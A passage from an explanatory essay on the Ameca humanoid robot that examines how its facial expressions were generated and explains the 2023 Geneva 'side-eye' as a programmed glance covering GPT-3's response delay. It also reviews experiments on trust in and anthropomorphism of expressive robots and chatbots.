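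### Motors and expressions

The full-size Ameca has separate motor modules for its eyebrows and nose, its eyeballs and eyelids, and its jaw and lips, according to Engineered Arts' manual. The whole robot has 61 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. The company's *Ameca Desktop* lists 32 for the head-and-shoulders model, including 27 that move the eyes, lips and other facial features. These manuals cover current robots, so the one in London may have differed in detail.

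Business Insider's 2023 article on Ameca's dreams reported that GPT-3 supplied the robot's facial expressions as well as its answers. Ameca's maker had shown this in a video on 31 March, two months before the London conference. Xu (2023), writing for the Chinese site i21st, described Ameca pausing briefly after each question, then answering with a matching expression.

Neither article explains how GPT-3 passed an expression to the motors. According to *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the software in robots with language models has usually attached one emotion label to a finished reply, and the robot has held a preset face for that label while speaking. If Ameca worked this way, a reply about an oppressive society might have received a label such as "fear" or "concern", and the motors would have moved the brows and mouth into a stored position.

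A single emotion label is a crude summary of a reply. Liu and colleagues had their own robot act out twenty replies and used a camera to check whether its face shifted when the emotional tone of the text did. With one label per reply, the face followed changes between pleasant and unpleasant no better than chance. When they read the tone from the model's internal state at every token, the face moved in the right direction 87.5% of the time. They gave their own system an advantage by scoring every method against that system's commands, but a face that holds one expression can't match a reply whose tone changes halfway through.

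With either method, the expression comes from the same model as the words. A frightened person's face can show a feeling they are trying to hide, so watching it can tell us something their words don't. Ameca's look of concern was probably chosen to suit the sentence about oppression, so it isn't additional evidence that Ameca meant it.

Engineered Arts explained in July 2023 that Ameca tries to make eye contact by default, using software that finds faces in images from the cameras in its eyeballs. But the company had programmed it to look away during the wait for an answer. Few people outside the company seem to have known this until a press conference in Geneva that month.

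### The eye-roll in Geneva

On 7 July 2023, nine humanoid robots took questions from reporters at the United Nations' AI for Good summit, with their creators beside them. One reporter asked Ameca whether it intended to "conduct a rebellion, or to rebel against" its creator, Will Jackson, who was sitting next to it. Ameca's pale blue eyes rolled to one side with what looked like exasperation. It then replied, "I'm not sure why you would think that", and added that its creator had "been nothing but kind to me" and that it was very happy with its situation.

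The BBC shared a clip, and the robot's eyes got more attention than its answer. Two days later, Business Insider's *An AI robot gave a side-eye and dodged the question* (2023) called the reply "snarky". Tangermann, in *Realistic Robot Awkwardly Dodges Question When Asked If It Will Rebel*, wrote that the robot's expressions "may have given away its true intentions". He was at least half joking, but the joke depends on the familiar assumption that a face can reveal what a speaker would rather hide. In Geneva, people used the robot's face as a reason to doubt a reassuring answer, whereas in London it had seemed to support a grim one.

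Jackson explained the movement in an email to Taylor on 10 July. GPT-3 needed about two seconds to answer. The company had programmed Ameca to break eye contact during that time by looking up and to the left, so that nobody would think the robot had frozen or missed the question. People often look away like this when they are thinking.

The robot's position spoiled the effect. Jackson said the company had used a desktop Ameca and placed it low. When a robot at eye level looks up, its gaze passes over the head of the person talking to it, but a lower robot's gaze can meet that person's eyes. This one was also looking to the side, so it appeared to give the reporter a sidelong glance.

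This explanation is plausible and can be checked, because a movement that covers a delay should also follow harmless questions. In September 2022, Tangermann had quoted the company's video caption, which similarly attributed the silences to the time needed to process speech and generate an answer. DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023) reports that the organisers in Geneva blamed the robots' delays on the internet connection. That differs from Jackson's account, but either a slow connection or a slow model would leave a gap to fill.

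Tangermann saw Ameca glance "back and forth", which doesn't quite fit Jackson's description of a look in one direction. The eye-contact software may have pulled the gaze back towards the reporter, though nobody has confirmed this. According to Taylor, Jackson also said that Ameca is not capable of sarcastic eye-rolls. Its motors could perform one, and GPT-3 was reportedly choosing some of its expressions, so he presumably meant that there was no sarcasm behind the movement.

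Jackson was writing about Geneva, so his explanation applies to London only by inference. The inference is fairly good for the annoyed look, because the London robot also had to wait for an OpenAI language model and the look came in the gap before its answer. The point about the low position may not apply, because the London robot could have been the full-size model. And a glance that fills a silence doesn't explain a look of concern during speech.

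### Experiments with humanlike machines

The most detailed recent experiment on expressive robots tested people's trust in them. In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening. For the others, it followed the same script without moving. A hidden person controlled both versions.

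Each man chatted with Pepper, then worked with it to choose survival items for a desert island and to rank paintings. Pepper argued for different choices, and the researchers counted how often the men changed their minds. After two sessions without errors, Pepper started interrupting, making irrelevant remarks and defending its choices with bad logic. Its influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half.

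*When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own article, reports that errors reduced trust in both the expressive, moving robot and the motionless one. When the moving robot made mistakes, a sensor on participants' foreheads recorded more activity in two brain regions, one that helps people notice broken expectations and one that helps them work out what others intend. The researchers did not find this coordinated activity with the motionless robot. They concluded that people treated the motionless robot's errors as malfunctions and the moving robot's errors as closer to bad manners.

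George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot, but the researchers' article, which is the more reliable source, does not make that claim. The article also acknowledges that all the participants were young men and that the study used only one robot design. Brain activity of this kind doesn't show that anyone believed Pepper had intentions, since people may also work harder to interpret a confusing machine. Still, the result resembles what happened in Geneva. The robot moved its eyes during a two-second pause that would just be a delay on a screen, and people took it for an attitude.

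Other experiments have found that a robot's body has little effect. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 60 people talked about a fictional young woman in need with either a Pepper robot or a voice chatbot on a laptop. GPT-4o wrote the words for both, in an empathetic or a neutral tone, with fifteen people in each of the four groups. The participants then said how many hours they would volunteer to help. The two robot groups averaged 3.7 hours and the two chatbot groups 3.8. Trust, likeability and sense of social presence did not differ significantly either.

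That is weak evidence that a body makes no difference. Individual answers varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of an hour. The reported statistics also don't match the sample size. A test with four groups and 60 people should have 56 degrees of freedom within groups (a count of independent pieces of data), but the paper gives 26, which would fit 30 people. The chatbot also had a voice, so the comparison can't show whether speech alone produced most of the effect.

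Humanlike conversation doesn't necessarily make people think there is a human mind behind a robot. In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) had 34 people talk to a robot controlled by either GPT-4o-mini or a hidden person. Each participant had four conversations and guessed after each one who was in control. They were right 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

The participants mistook the hidden person for AI in 50 of 68 conversations, and mistook the AI for a person in only 15 of 68. They usually guessed AI whoever was answering, perhaps because the voice was synthetic in both cases. They also gave "Response too slow" as a reason 90 times, and the researchers had delayed the AI's replies to imitate human typing. The participants' reasons show how much pauses can shape people's impression of a robot, and why Engineered Arts wanted to disguise them.

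Most people do not seem to credit chatbots with feelings. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated AI systems, animals and objects from a picture and a short description. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. A robot dog was the highest-rated AI on this measure, but it scored well below an ant. Ladak and colleagues also review an earlier study of eight AI systems, in which people attributed the most feeling to Sophia and Atlas, the two humanlike robots. A humanlike shape may raise the ratings from a very low level, but these two robots also differ from the other systems in many ways besides shape.

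Words can have a similar effect without a face. In another experiment that Ladak and colleagues describe, people rated ChatGPT as having more of a mind after reading three of its replies. The review *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) argues that conversation may be enough to make children treat a chatbot as humanlike, whatever it looks like. If this is also true of adults, Ameca seemed humanlike partly because of its fluent answer, and viewers attributed some of that effect to its face.

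None of these experiments tested people who had only watched a short video of a robot, which is how nearly everyone encountered the nightmare answer. Many viewers may have shared the clip because it was strange or funny, without believing that Ameca felt anything. A good experiment would show some people the London clip, play others only the sound and give a third group the transcript, then ask all of them whether the speaker was afraid and how likely the scenario was. It could also compare how many people in each group wanted to share it, since seeing a face may increase sharing much more than belief.

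### The maker's part

Engineered Arts wants people to respond to Ameca as they would to a person. On its product page, the company says the desktop model can "strike an instant rapport with anybody", and on its July 2023 page it says a raised eyebrow "can be worth a thousand words". The programmed glance has the same purpose. Jackson said people would understand it as a sign that the robot was thinking, which they do because they know the gesture from other people. But people also look away from a question out of contempt or embarrassment, so the company could not ensure that viewers would see the glance only as a sign of thinking.

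The company also encouraged people to think the robot had a self. Its caption to the September 2022 video described the model's prompt as "giving the robot a description of self" and called the result "pure AI". Jackson's company also used the narrative about the dangers of AI to promote the demonstration, including the question "Will robots take over the world?" in the video's title. Ten months later, according to Business Insider's *No, that AI robot didn't side-eye a question* (2023), Jackson considered that narrative damaging and wished people would focus more on how the robots work.

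Yet Jackson told Taylor that language models have no emotions, and in the article on Ameca's dreams he called its human qualities "an illusion, sometimes quite a powerful one". The desktop manual also includes a warning that the robot is not designed to deliver important factual information, such as fire escape directions. By that standard, its views on the future of humanity should not be relied on either.

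Some of the disclaimers are now written in the first person, as if Ameca were speaking. UNLEASH's *Ameca AI Robot*, a biography for a 2025 conference, includes the line "While I don't have consciousness or emotions, I can mimic human expressions". This is better than no disclaimer, but a plain statement from the company would be clearer, because the first person makes the denial of an inner life sound like someone confiding it.

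Engineered Arts bears some responsibility for how people read Ameca's face, because it designed the expressions and knew how persuasive they were. It bears less for the London headlines, because the clip appears to be news footage and journalists added the fear themselves. The company could make the eye movements harder to misread while keeping the expressive face. The current full-size Ameca has coloured LEDs that show its interaction mode, and a light that meant "processing" could be shown during a two-second silence without looking like an opinion about the question.
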